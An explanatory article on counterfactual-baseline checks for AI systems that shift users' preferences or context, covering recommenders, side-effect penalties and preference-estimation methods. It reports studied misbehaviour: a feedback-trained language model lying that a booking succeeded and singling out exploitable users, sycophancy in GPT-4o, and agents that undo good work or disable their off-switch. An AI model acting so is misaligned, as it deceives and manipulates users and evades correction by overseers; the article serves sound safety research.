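# Counterfactual-baseline checks for AI-induced shifts in users' preferences and context

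## How a system can score better by changing its users or its context

A counterfactual-baseline check estimates how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system has changed its users or the conditions in which it works. It compares what happened while the system was in use with an estimate of what would have happened without its influence. The check matters most for systems that learn from their users' reactions, such as those that choose posts for a social network or write replies in a chat. These systems are scored on the reactions of people they also influence, so a rising score can mean that the system has got better at its task or that its users have become easier to please.

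### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely measure what they want a system to achieve, so they use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. The editors of a news site, for example, may want readers who are well informed and glad they visited, but they count clicks because they can't measure that directly. Clicks and star ratings are common proxies, and they are useful as long as they rise and fall with what the designers want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once somebody optimises it. If the site rewards clicks, it will fill with headlines that promise more than the articles deliver, and clicks will go up while readers learn no more than before.

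In the headline case, the readers don't change, and the problem is the gap between clicks and value. The problem is harder when the right target depends on the context and the system can change the context. Context here means everything outside the system that affects how its actions score, including its users' preferences, who its users are, and its own earlier outputs. For example, what makes a good front page depends on who reads it and what they care about, and the front page affects both. The system can then shift the context towards one where the proxy is easy to satisfy, and readers may sincerely want what they click on.

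Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Training rewards the assistant for her later satisfaction, which rises more when it soothes her worries about health than when it constantly encourages her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but truly content. Comparing the assistant's score with her present wishes reveals nothing wrong, because the two have changed together. The problem is visible only when the result is compared with another standard, such as what Alice wanted at the start or what she would have come to want without the assistant.

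### Two ways to change the readers

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting users better or by making them more predictable.

Suppose half of a news site's visits come from readers who follow a single subject, and the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 90 percent of the time. The other half come from people who read widely, and it predicts their clicks correctly 60 percent of the time. Accuracy over all visits is then 75 percent. Better predictions for the wide readers would raise that figure, as the designers intend. But accuracy could also rise without the recommender getting any better at understanding readers. If half of the wide readers gave up on the site, the single-subject readers would make up two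 thirds of the visits, and accuracy would rise to 80 percent. If all the wide readers stayed but their tastes narrowed until the recommender could predict their clicks 80 percent of the time, accuracy would reach 85 percent.

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs that is caused by the system's own behaviour. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Inputs also change for reasons unrelated to the system's behaviour, as when a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data encounters snow in winter.

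The two forms of the shift correspond to the two factors in an elementary identity. Write $x$ for a reader and $y$ for the article that the reader clicks. Then

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

A covariate shift is a change in who the users are, $P(x)$. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. A concept shift is a change in what a given user wants, $P(y \mid x)$. Krueger and colleagues give the illusory truth effect as an example. People who have seen a false story once find it more credible afterwards, and presumably take more interest in similar stories.

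Covariate shift may also affect language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an earlier experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Building on this, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, took pairs of identical models and trained one copy on feedback from a synthetic audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other on feedback from one that was 90 percent Republican. On 160 survey questions not used in training, the two copies gave different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the type of model, and in every run the average difference was in the direction of the audience's politics. In an agent-based model, which simulated many users repeatedly choosing a chatbot, small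 differences between chatbots attracted different audiences, whose feedback widened the differences. The 90/10 split is a deliberate stress test and the feedback is artificial, so the result establishes a possible mechanism but not how far it operates today.

Auto-induced shifts can be good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, the drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, so the device has changed its own data as intended. The designers of the news recommender, by contrast, wanted better predictions for their existing readers. A shift in the data is therefore not proof of misconduct, and judging it requires comparing it with what the designers intended.

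### Why long horizons reward influence, and why short ones do not prevent it

A system's horizon is the stretch of future over which it adds up its score. A myopic, or short-horizon, recommender picks whatever is likeliest to earn a click now. Designers increasingly aim at engagement over the long term, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, observe, and they typically use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. Carroll and Foote's paper of 2024 expresses the total that such a system maximises as

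$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, $a_t$ is the article that the recommender shows at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the surroundings, and $R$ is the reward. The subscript $\theta_t$ is the reader's state of mind at that step, including all the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect whether she clicks. The next state of mind, $\theta_{t+1}$, depends partly on $a_t$. When $H$ is 1, the sum has a single term, and the reader judges the article in the state of mind she already has. With a longer horizon, earlier articles affect the state of mind in which she judges later ones.

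Suppose that showing a sensational story loses the site two clicks today but gives the reader a taste that brings one extra click on each later day. The story reduces clicks over one day, but over thirty days it gains 29 and loses only two, so a system that maximises total clicks over thirty days will show it. In Carroll and Foote's example about conspiracy theories, influencing the user is worthwhile at any horizon above two steps. A taste can be worth cultivating because the site has more material to serve it, or because people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones. The 2022 paper cites Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) and Krueger and colleagues for the argument that long-term optimisation creates such incentives.

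Keeping the recommender myopic only partly prevents shifts in users' preferences. A myopic recommender shows a reader the subject she likes best. If exposure strengthens liking, she comes to prefer that subject even more, and the recommender shows her more of it. This drift happens even though the objective doesn't reward it. In the 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences to one spot, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

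People can also introduce a long horizon by how they select among myopic systems. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with several types of readers, in which types more loyal to the site visit more often. A type's loyalty rises or falls depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic always grows. The recommender learned only to predict the current click. In a second version, the researchers trained twenty recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Accuracy rose faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and the audience typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, the selected ones caused more change than unselected ones of equal accuracy; below that level they caused less. The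 researchers had built the shifts into their simulation, so the finding concerns only how selection altered those shifts, but their simpler unit tests for hidden incentives gave consistent results.

Companies select among systems in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined the language models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations. In controlled seven-day trials, seven of eight newly deployed models raised engagement, the best by 19.4 percent on the team's measure of engagement depth. A week is long enough for one conversation to affect a user before the next. The gain may come from better conversation or from users coming to want more of it, and engagement measures cannot distinguish the two.

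### Language models that learn from users' feedback

A chatbot can raise its score by influencing a user within a single exchange, because the user rates the reply just after reading it, and the reply may have swayed the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained model of Meta's on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, and conversations lasted one or two turns. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour had appeared or grown worse in all four situations tested. When a booking tool failed, the model's replies said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When users hesitated over a harmful act, such as trying cigarettes, the replies left out the drawbacks. More users then went ahead, and their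 good experience could raise the ratings that followed. In a further test in a therapy-like setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else.

The model influences users in the strict sense in the booking and advice conversations, where its replies change what they decide to do. In the therapy-like and political conversations, it mostly agrees with what the user already wants or believes. Williams and colleagues also concede that the advice set-up, in which harm leads to good ratings, is unrealistic. Their experiment is best read as proof that ordinary training will teach a model to exploit users for better ratings when it can. It provides little evidence about how often real users can be exploited this way.

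A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic, or prone to flattery and agreement. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. Willison (2025) quotes the company's judgement that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That approach also carries a risk, because a system can raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

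Flattery of this kind affects people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward replies that changed users' judgments and intentions, although the experiment did not train one.

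*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from user feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions drew a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the researchers also tested a standard preference model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer and that developers use as a reward in training. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 candidate replies, choosing from more candidates barely changed how often the chosen reply was of the risky kind. Training on a curated preference model may therefore be less dangerous than training on raw user ratings. The researchers note that they had no counterfactual data on how the same users would have rated a different reply.

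### The four parts of a baseline check

A baseline check tries to supply that missing comparison. A record of how users changed is not enough by itself, because people also change for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, readers become interested in an election and later lose interest whatever a recommender shows them. The check therefore needs a counterfactual baseline, which describes how users or the context would have changed without the system's influence, or under a stated substitute for it.

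The first part of the check is to choose that baseline. For the news site, it might be how readers' interests would have changed if the front page had simply listed articles in order of publication. Nobody can observe this for people who did use the recommender, so the second part is to estimate it, perhaps from a comparison group or a model of how readers behave. The third is to measure how far the actual change departs from that estimate. If the share of readers who follow only one subject rose from 40 to 60 percent in a year, and would have risen to an estimated 48 percent without the recommender, the departure is 12 of the 20 percentage points.

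The fourth part is a consequence for the system. Its designers may hold back a release, subtract a penalty from the score, or alter the training so that clicks won by changing the reader no longer count. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 proposal has all four parts. They want designers to estimate and judge the shifts before deploying a recommender, so the designers must predict how readers would respond to a system that is new to those readers.

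## Choosing the baseline: what would have happened without the system

To estimate how far a recommender has changed a reader, designers have to choose a baseline to compare her with, and the choice affects the estimate. Suppose a news site measures a reader's interest in crime stories on a scale from 0 to 1. Her interest is 0.50 when she starts using the site's recommender and 0.80 five weeks later. Without the recommender, her interest would have risen to 0.55 because a murder trial was in the news. If the site had shown her random stories, it would have risen to 0.52, since most of them would have had nothing to do with the trial.

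| Baseline | Interest after five weeks under the baseline | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial interest | 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| No recommender | 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 |
| Random items | 0.52 | 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 |

The reader behaves the same way in every row. The figures differ because the part of the change attributed to the recommender depends on the baseline.

### Initial preferences and random items

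Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to use, because designers only need to record where the reader started. But this baseline attributes every later change to the recommender, including the 0.05 that the trial would have caused anyway. Carroll and colleagues considered it in 2022 and called it very crude. It can also understate the recommender's effect. Suppose the reader had been losing interest in crime and would have fallen to 0.40 if left alone. The recommender's effect would then be 0.40, but a comparison with her starting point would still show 0.30. Something similar happened in the 2022 simulations, where users who saw random items drifted in the opposite direction from users of the trained recommenders.

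Carroll and colleagues also proposed a baseline that allows for such drift. Ideally, they would like to know how preferences would develop in a person who could see and absorb everything on offer and choose freely from it. No such person exists, so they substitute a recommender that shows random items and call the resulting change the natural preference shift. A random recommender doesn't select stories in a way that might steer the reader or give her a slanted idea of what is available. Comparing a recommender with this baseline therefore separates the effect of how it chooses stories from the effect of reading stories on the site at all.

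The 2022 paper calls both baselines "safe shifts", meaning preference changes that designers have decided to trust and measure departures from. It doesn't claim to identify which changes are good. It acknowledges that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so some harmless recommenders will look suspicious.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare a system with one that does nothing. They assume that the system has an action $a_{\text{noop}}$ with no effect ("noop" is short for "no operation"). The inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, takes that action at every step. As before, $\theta_t$ is the reader's state of mind at step $t$. Her states of mind over the whole period form a trajectory,

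$$\xi^{\theta} = (\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1}).$$

Three definitions follow. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over these trajectories under the inaction policy, $P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. A policy $\pi$ influences the reader if it produces a different distribution:

$$P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Finally, an objective creates an incentive for influence if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under the objective.

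The definition of influence is very broad. It covers the whole trajectory, so a recommender that pushed the reader's interest to 0.80 in the third week and let it fall back to 0.55 by the fifth would still have influenced her. It also has no threshold, so a shift of 0.01 counts as influence just as a shift of 0.25 does. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that many real environments are so sensitive that any ordinary action leads to a different future. A check that treated every difference as a fault would therefore favour systems that never act. To avoid this, designers need a measure of the size and kind of a departure as well as a baseline.

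Under this definition, an objective creates no incentive for influence if even one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution alone. Training could still produce another optimal policy that does influence the reader.

### Default policies, assumed rules and frozen states

Doing nothing and showing random items are both default policies, which designers substitute for the system. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) compares this approach with two simpler ones. It divides the world into a robust state $S$, for which designers can write a sensible reward, and a delicate state $Z$, such as a person's political views, for which a reward is hard to write and which deliberate influence can easily harm. When judging an action, all three approaches replace the delicate state's future value with an imagined one, $\bar z$, but they differ in where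 $\bar z$ comes from.

| Intervention | Value of the delicate state $n$ steps ahead | Conditions for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$: a forecast under a trusted default policy $\bar\pi$ | Designers can simulate the full system well |
| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$: a forecast from an assumed rule $\hat p$ | Designers know how the state tends to change naturally |
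| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$: the state at its present value | Designers can record the state and expect little change |
| Ordinary training | $\bar z \sim p_{\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$: a forecast under the system's own policy $\pi$ | No baseline, so the incentive to control the state remains |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. For the news site, the trusted policy might be to list front-page stories in order of publication. The recommender's effect would be the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened under that policy, so designers would have to predict how readers would respond to the chronological page.

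A state baseline avoids that prediction. The site's designers might assume that interest in crime grows by 0.01 a week. This gives the right answer in the five-week example, where interest without the recommender reaches 0.55. But if the trial had been more sensational and had raised interest to 0.65 by itself, the rule would still give 0.55, and the extra 0.10 would count as the recommender's effect.

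With a fixed state, the result depends on when the designers freeze it. Freezing the reader's interest at 0.50 on the first day is the same as using her initial preferences. If they freeze it after two weeks, when it might be 0.62, they accept the first 0.12 of change without checking what caused it. Farquhar and colleagues class an earlier proposal, in which a system learns a model of a person's preferences and then stops updating it, as a fixed-state intervention.

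All three baselines also require that the imagined value $\bar z$ not depend, even indirectly, on the action that designers are judging. If the recommender's choice of story could change the baseline, the recommender could again raise the score by influencing the reader.

### Two faults from research on side effects

Researchers had already faced this choice when they studied side effects, the damage that a system does in passing because its reward doesn't mention it. A robot that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment, so that at each step the robot receives

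$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines in small grid-based simulations. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the robot began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had acted as it did up to its last action, then done nothing instead of that action. They combined each baseline with several measures of distance from it. Two of these were relative reachability,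 which is the average loss in how easily the robot can reach other states, and attainable utility, which is the change in how well it could pursue a range of other goals.

A starting-state baseline penalises the robot for changes that it did not cause. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the robot walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the penalty rises. To avoid this, the robot learned to take the dish off the belt, with either of the two distance measures described above. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the robot scored close to 1.

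The equivalent for a recommender would be to work against changes readers undergo on their own. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 example about conspiracy theories, a system evaluates every outcome by the initial preferences of a user named Bob. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one, and even to draw him back if he loses interest. The 2022 paper similarly warns that a system whose only aim is to stay close to initial preferences would actively try to keep them from changing.

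The inaction baseline can also reward a robot for undoing its own good work. In another simulation, a vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot incurs a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. Many of the robots learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The versions that reliably avoided it ignored reversible changes, so they did not penalize lifting the vase.

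A news site could do the same with beliefs. Suppose a reader believes a false rumour about a vaccine and would go on believing it without the site. The site earns a reward when she learns that the rumour is false. Her corrected belief then differs from the baseline every week. After earning the reward, the site could reduce the penalty by showing her the rumour again until she believed it.

The stepwise baseline removed both faults in these tests. The robot is penalized for lifting the vase only once, when it earns the reward. It receives no further penalty at the next step, because doing nothing would then leave the vase safe. It receives no penalty for the customer's meal, which would have happened whether or not the robot acted. However, the simulations were simple, and the researchers gave the robots a perfect model of what would follow from doing nothing, which no recommender has for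 its readers.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) links each baseline to an assumption about how people shape the world to suit themselves. With a starting-state baseline, designers assume that people had already arranged the initial state to suit them. With an inaction baseline, they assume that people had already started processes that suit them. With a stepwise baseline, they assume that people keep adjusting those processes in response to what the system does. The last assumption is more plausible for a factory robot than for a recommender, because a worker can put back a crate that the robot has moved, while a reader whose preferences have shifted may no longer see anything to correct.

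### How a weekly reset hides delayed effects

Because the stepwise baseline restarts at every step, it can count the later results of an action as natural. Suppose the recommender promotes crime stories heavily in the first week only, which leads the reader to join a discussion group about unsolved murders. After that, the group raises her interest by 0.06 a week whatever the site shows her. Her interest rises from 0.50 to 0.56 in the first week and reaches 0.80 after five weeks. Without the recommender, she would never have joined the group, and her interest would have grown by 0.01 a week to 0.55.

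| Week | Interest at the end of the week | If the recommender had done nothing that week | Departure in that week | If the recommender had done nothing since the start | Departure since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

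From the second week on, the reader already belongs to the group, so her interest would have risen by the same amount if the recommender had done nothing. The weekly departures therefore add up to 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 counts as natural growth, although the recommender started it. The reset would be harmless if there were no group and the recommender itself added 0.05 every week, because the five weekly departures would then add up to the full 0.25. The reader's scores would be identical in both cases, so designers can't tell from the scores alone whether a weekly baseline is safe.

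Turner and colleagues ran into the same problem with a penalty that they call attainable utility preservation:

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \right|.$$

The term $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ is the most that the agent could still achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. In the example, the agent's only goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point per step, and somebody will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The experiments count each step 0.996 times as much as the one before, so disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would make the penalty 250. In the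 experiments, an agent using this one-step comparison failed the off-switch test.

Both Turner's and Krakovna's teams suggest looking further ahead. After each action, designers project two futures, one that follows the action and one that follows doing nothing. The system takes no further action in either. In the reader's case, the projections from the first week end at 0.80 and 0.55, so the penalty for that week's promotion reflects the full difference of 0.25.

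Looking ahead does not solve the problem of repairs. Suppose that after two weeks, with the reader's interest at 0.62, the recommender leads her to other subjects and she leaves the group. Her interest then grows by only 0.01 a week and ends at 0.65. Against a baseline that runs from the start, the repair cuts the induced shift from 0.25 to 0.10. Under the weekly baseline, the original 0.25 remains. If the penalty applies to changes in either direction, the repair adds another 0.15, because doing nothing at that point would have led to 0.80.

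Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, describes an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. Once open, the door stays open by default, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close it. In the version that Lindner and colleagues discuss, wind then blows through the open door and knocks over a vase. They distinguish between undoing a means and undoing an end. An agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means to reach the shop, but it should not put a rescued vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was the goal. A baseline that runs from the start encourages both kinds of undoing, whereas a stepwise baseline encourages neither.

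Krakovna proposes keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent would lose more than it gained by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that the continuing reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. They concluded in 2021 that the problem was unsolved. For recommenders, too, a baseline alone cannot separate means from ends, so designers have to specify which changes in a reader the system was meant to cause.

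### When there is no untouched state to compare with

Randomly chosen items still influence users. Farquhar and colleagues ran a random recommender in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, and readers' preferences still drifted. Comparing a recommender with a random one cancels any effect the two share, so the comparison can miss harm that comes from heavy use of the site. The baseline also depends on the stock of stories. If a third of a site's articles are about crime, about a third of a random selection will be too, and a change in what the editors commission will change the "natural" shift. Designers who want to compare ways of ranking the same stories may find this baseline acceptable, but it does not measure the effect of the site as a whole.

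Doing nothing may also be harmful once a system is in use. A news site has to show some front page, and a blank one would drive readers away. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. A harmful default can therefore hide harm that the system causes. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of inaction, one where the system is present but inactive and one where it was never deployed. These can differ greatly for a chatbot. A user who gets no reply may wait, while a user who never had a chatbot may ask a friend.

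Where doing nothing makes no sense, designers can use a policy they trust as the baseline, such as following the road or listing stories by date. Lindner and colleagues warn that building a safe default from expert knowledge takes time and is not always feasible, and they regard the problem as open for tasks that need continuous control. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still leaves the choice to designers, who must supply the "distinguished baseline action" relative to which it defines attainable utility preservation. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that an inaction policy is hard to specify in practice, and they recommended extra caution about influence in settings where specifying one is especially hard. Even a well-specified default may not lead to a desirable outcome.

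Long exposure makes the starting point itself doubtful. Suppose the reader had already used the site for six years when the five weeks began, and that without it her interest in crime would have been 0.35 instead of 0.50. Taking the recommender away for five weeks would show what happens when an experienced user stops, which in the example is an interest of 0.55. If she had never used the site, the same trial might have raised her interest from 0.35 to 0.40, and the recommender's total effect would be 0.40 instead of 0.25. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the first starts from a state that anyone can observe. Asking her again what she wants would not recover the other state because, as Carroll and colleagues note, people whose preferences a system has already locked in may simply say that they want to stay as they are.

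## Estimating how users' preferences would have drifted

A news site's logs record which stories each reader saw and clicked, but not how interested she was in crime stories or how interested she would have been under a baseline. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed inferring both from the logs. They train a neural network to estimate a reader's preferences from her past clicks, then use it as a simulated reader to test other recommenders.

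### Why clicks alone do not reveal preferences

Suppose half the stories on a front page are about crime, and half of a reader's clicks go to them. Five weeks later, 80 percent of her clicks go to crime stories. Her taste may have changed, or the site may simply have begun to fill 80 percent of the page with crime. To tell these apart, designers need a choice model, an assumed rule that links a user's hidden preferences to the items she picks. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, which is common in economics:

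$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) = \frac{e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t}}{\sum_{x' \in s_t} e^{\beta\, x'^\top u_t}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the slate, the list of items on offer at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the item the user picks. Her preferences $u_t$ and each item $x$ are lists of numbers, and the product $x^\top u_t$ is the item's value to her. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the item she values most. When $\beta$ is zero she picks at random, and when it is large she nearly always picks that item.

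In their experiments a slate is a mixture of content types, so they also weight each type by its share of the slate, $P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t}$. With only two types of story, the rule becomes a simple statement about odds:

$$\frac{\text{clicks on crime}}{\text{clicks on other stories}} = \frac{\text{crime stories shown}}{\text{other stories shown}} \times e^{\beta v},$$

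where $v$ is how much more the reader values a crime story than another story. With $\beta$ set to 1, the two explanations of her clicks give different answers.

| | Crime stories on the page | Clicks on crime stories | Inferred $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Five weeks later, if the page changed | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Five weeks later, if her taste changed | 50% | 80% | 1.39 |

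Users' behaviour can change a lot while their preferences stay the same. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, examined public logs from a Chinese short-video app that occasionally replaced a video in a user's list with one drawn at random from a fixed pool. They compared the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos over the same 17 days. On average, users watched 34 percent of a video in normal service but only 13 percent of a randomly inserted one. Averaged over 38 content categories, 73 percent of the gap came from users watching the same video for longer in normal service, and the rest from differences in how often each video appeared. Zhang and colleagues do not claim a causal explanation, but one obvious possibility is that the recommender gave each video to people likely to enjoy it. A designer who treated watching time as a direct measure of preference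 would mistake the shorter viewing of random videos for a sharp drop in users' interests.

The choice model has to come from outside the logs. If $\beta$ is unknown, 80 percent of clicks on a half-and-half page could mean that $v$ is 1.39 and $\beta$ is 1, or that $v$ is 0.35 and $\beta$ is 4. The reader may care much more about crime, or only slightly more but click very consistently. Some statistical methods jointly estimate how a hidden state changes and how it relates to behaviour. Carroll and colleagues considered one of them, the Baum-Welch algorithm, but it assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions, and they expect neither to hold for people. Designers could avoid the problem by predicting clicks and judging only changes in clicks, but they would no longer be measuring preferences.

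### From past clicks to a belief about preferences

The network is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, here a very small one with two layers. Its input is everything the reader has seen and picked so far. Its output is a belief about her next preferences, meaning a probability for each set of preferences she might have. The choice model then turns this belief into a prediction of her next pick:

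$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\; P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

The subscript $0{:}t$ means all steps from 0 to $t$. The first factor in the sum is the choice model, and the second is the network's belief.

Suppose the belief gives a 60 percent chance that the reader strongly prefers crime, with $e^{\beta v} = 4$, and a 40 percent chance that she has no preference. On a page that is half crime stories, she would click on crime 80 percent of the time if she has the strong preference and 50 percent of the time if she has none. The predicted chance of a crime click is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68 percent.

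The log records what the user clicked, and training adjusts the network to make that click more probable. If she clicked a crime story, an 80 percent belief that she has the strong preference for crime would have predicted the click better, because it gives a crime click a probability of 74 percent. Over thousands of histories, the network learns which sequences of pages and clicks tend to precede which later clicks, and so learns how preferences drift without being given a rule for it.

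The next front page affects predicted clicks only through the choice model and does not change the belief about the reader's interests. A page full of crime stories therefore raises the predicted share of crime clicks without raising the reader's estimated interest in crime.

Even with a correct choice model, different beliefs can fit the same clicks. In the example, certainty that the reader has a moderate preference, with $e^{\beta v}$ of about 2.1, also predicts 68 percent. Under this belief everybody is mildly interested in crime, whereas under the original one some readers are devoted to it and the others are indifferent. On a page with only 20 percent crime stories, the two beliefs would predict 35 and 38 percent respectively, so varied pages help to separate them, though slowly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief may be impossible to identify from choices. They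 found no problem in practice, which they credit to the network's restricted output, a blend of four bell-shaped curves.

### Simulating readers under another recommender

Once designers have the network, they can run it forward under a recommender that readers have never used. The procedure starts from a reader's real history and then repeats four steps.

1. The network turns the history so far into a belief about the reader's next preferences.
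2. The recommender under study produces the next slate from the same history.
3. The choice model combines the belief and the slate into a probability for each item, and the program draws one pick at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the pick to the history, as if they were real, and returns to the first step.

When it reaches the chosen horizon, the program goes back to the real history and starts again. After many runs, it averages the beliefs for each step. The random draw in the third step makes the runs differ. The simulated reader above clicks on a crime story in about 68 of every 100 runs, after which later beliefs lean further towards crime, while in the other runs they lean away from it. The runs spread out roughly as a group of real readers with the same history would.

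Running the procedure with a recommender that shows random items gives the natural preference shift, and running it with the recommender the site is considering gives the shift to expect under that system. The reader's figures of 0.52 and 0.80 in the earlier example could both come from such runs before deployment.

These runs start with the reader as she is today, so they leave out any change that her earlier years on the site caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore also describe a way to start from her initial preferences. One network estimates those preferences from her later clicks, and another predicts how they would have developed under a different recommender. Her history under that recommender was never logged, so they train the second network to reconstruct her actual history from the estimated starting point, and then change the slates. This loses some information, because the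 starting point leaves out parts of her state of mind other than her preferences, such as what she expected the site to show her. The random recommender's slates don't depend on what she picks, so in that case the network can predict her preferences directly, without simulated clicks.

### Tests on simulated users

Nobody can directly observe a real user's preferences to check an estimate, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle, and users valued an item more the closer its direction was to their own. Most users' preferences started near 130 degrees.

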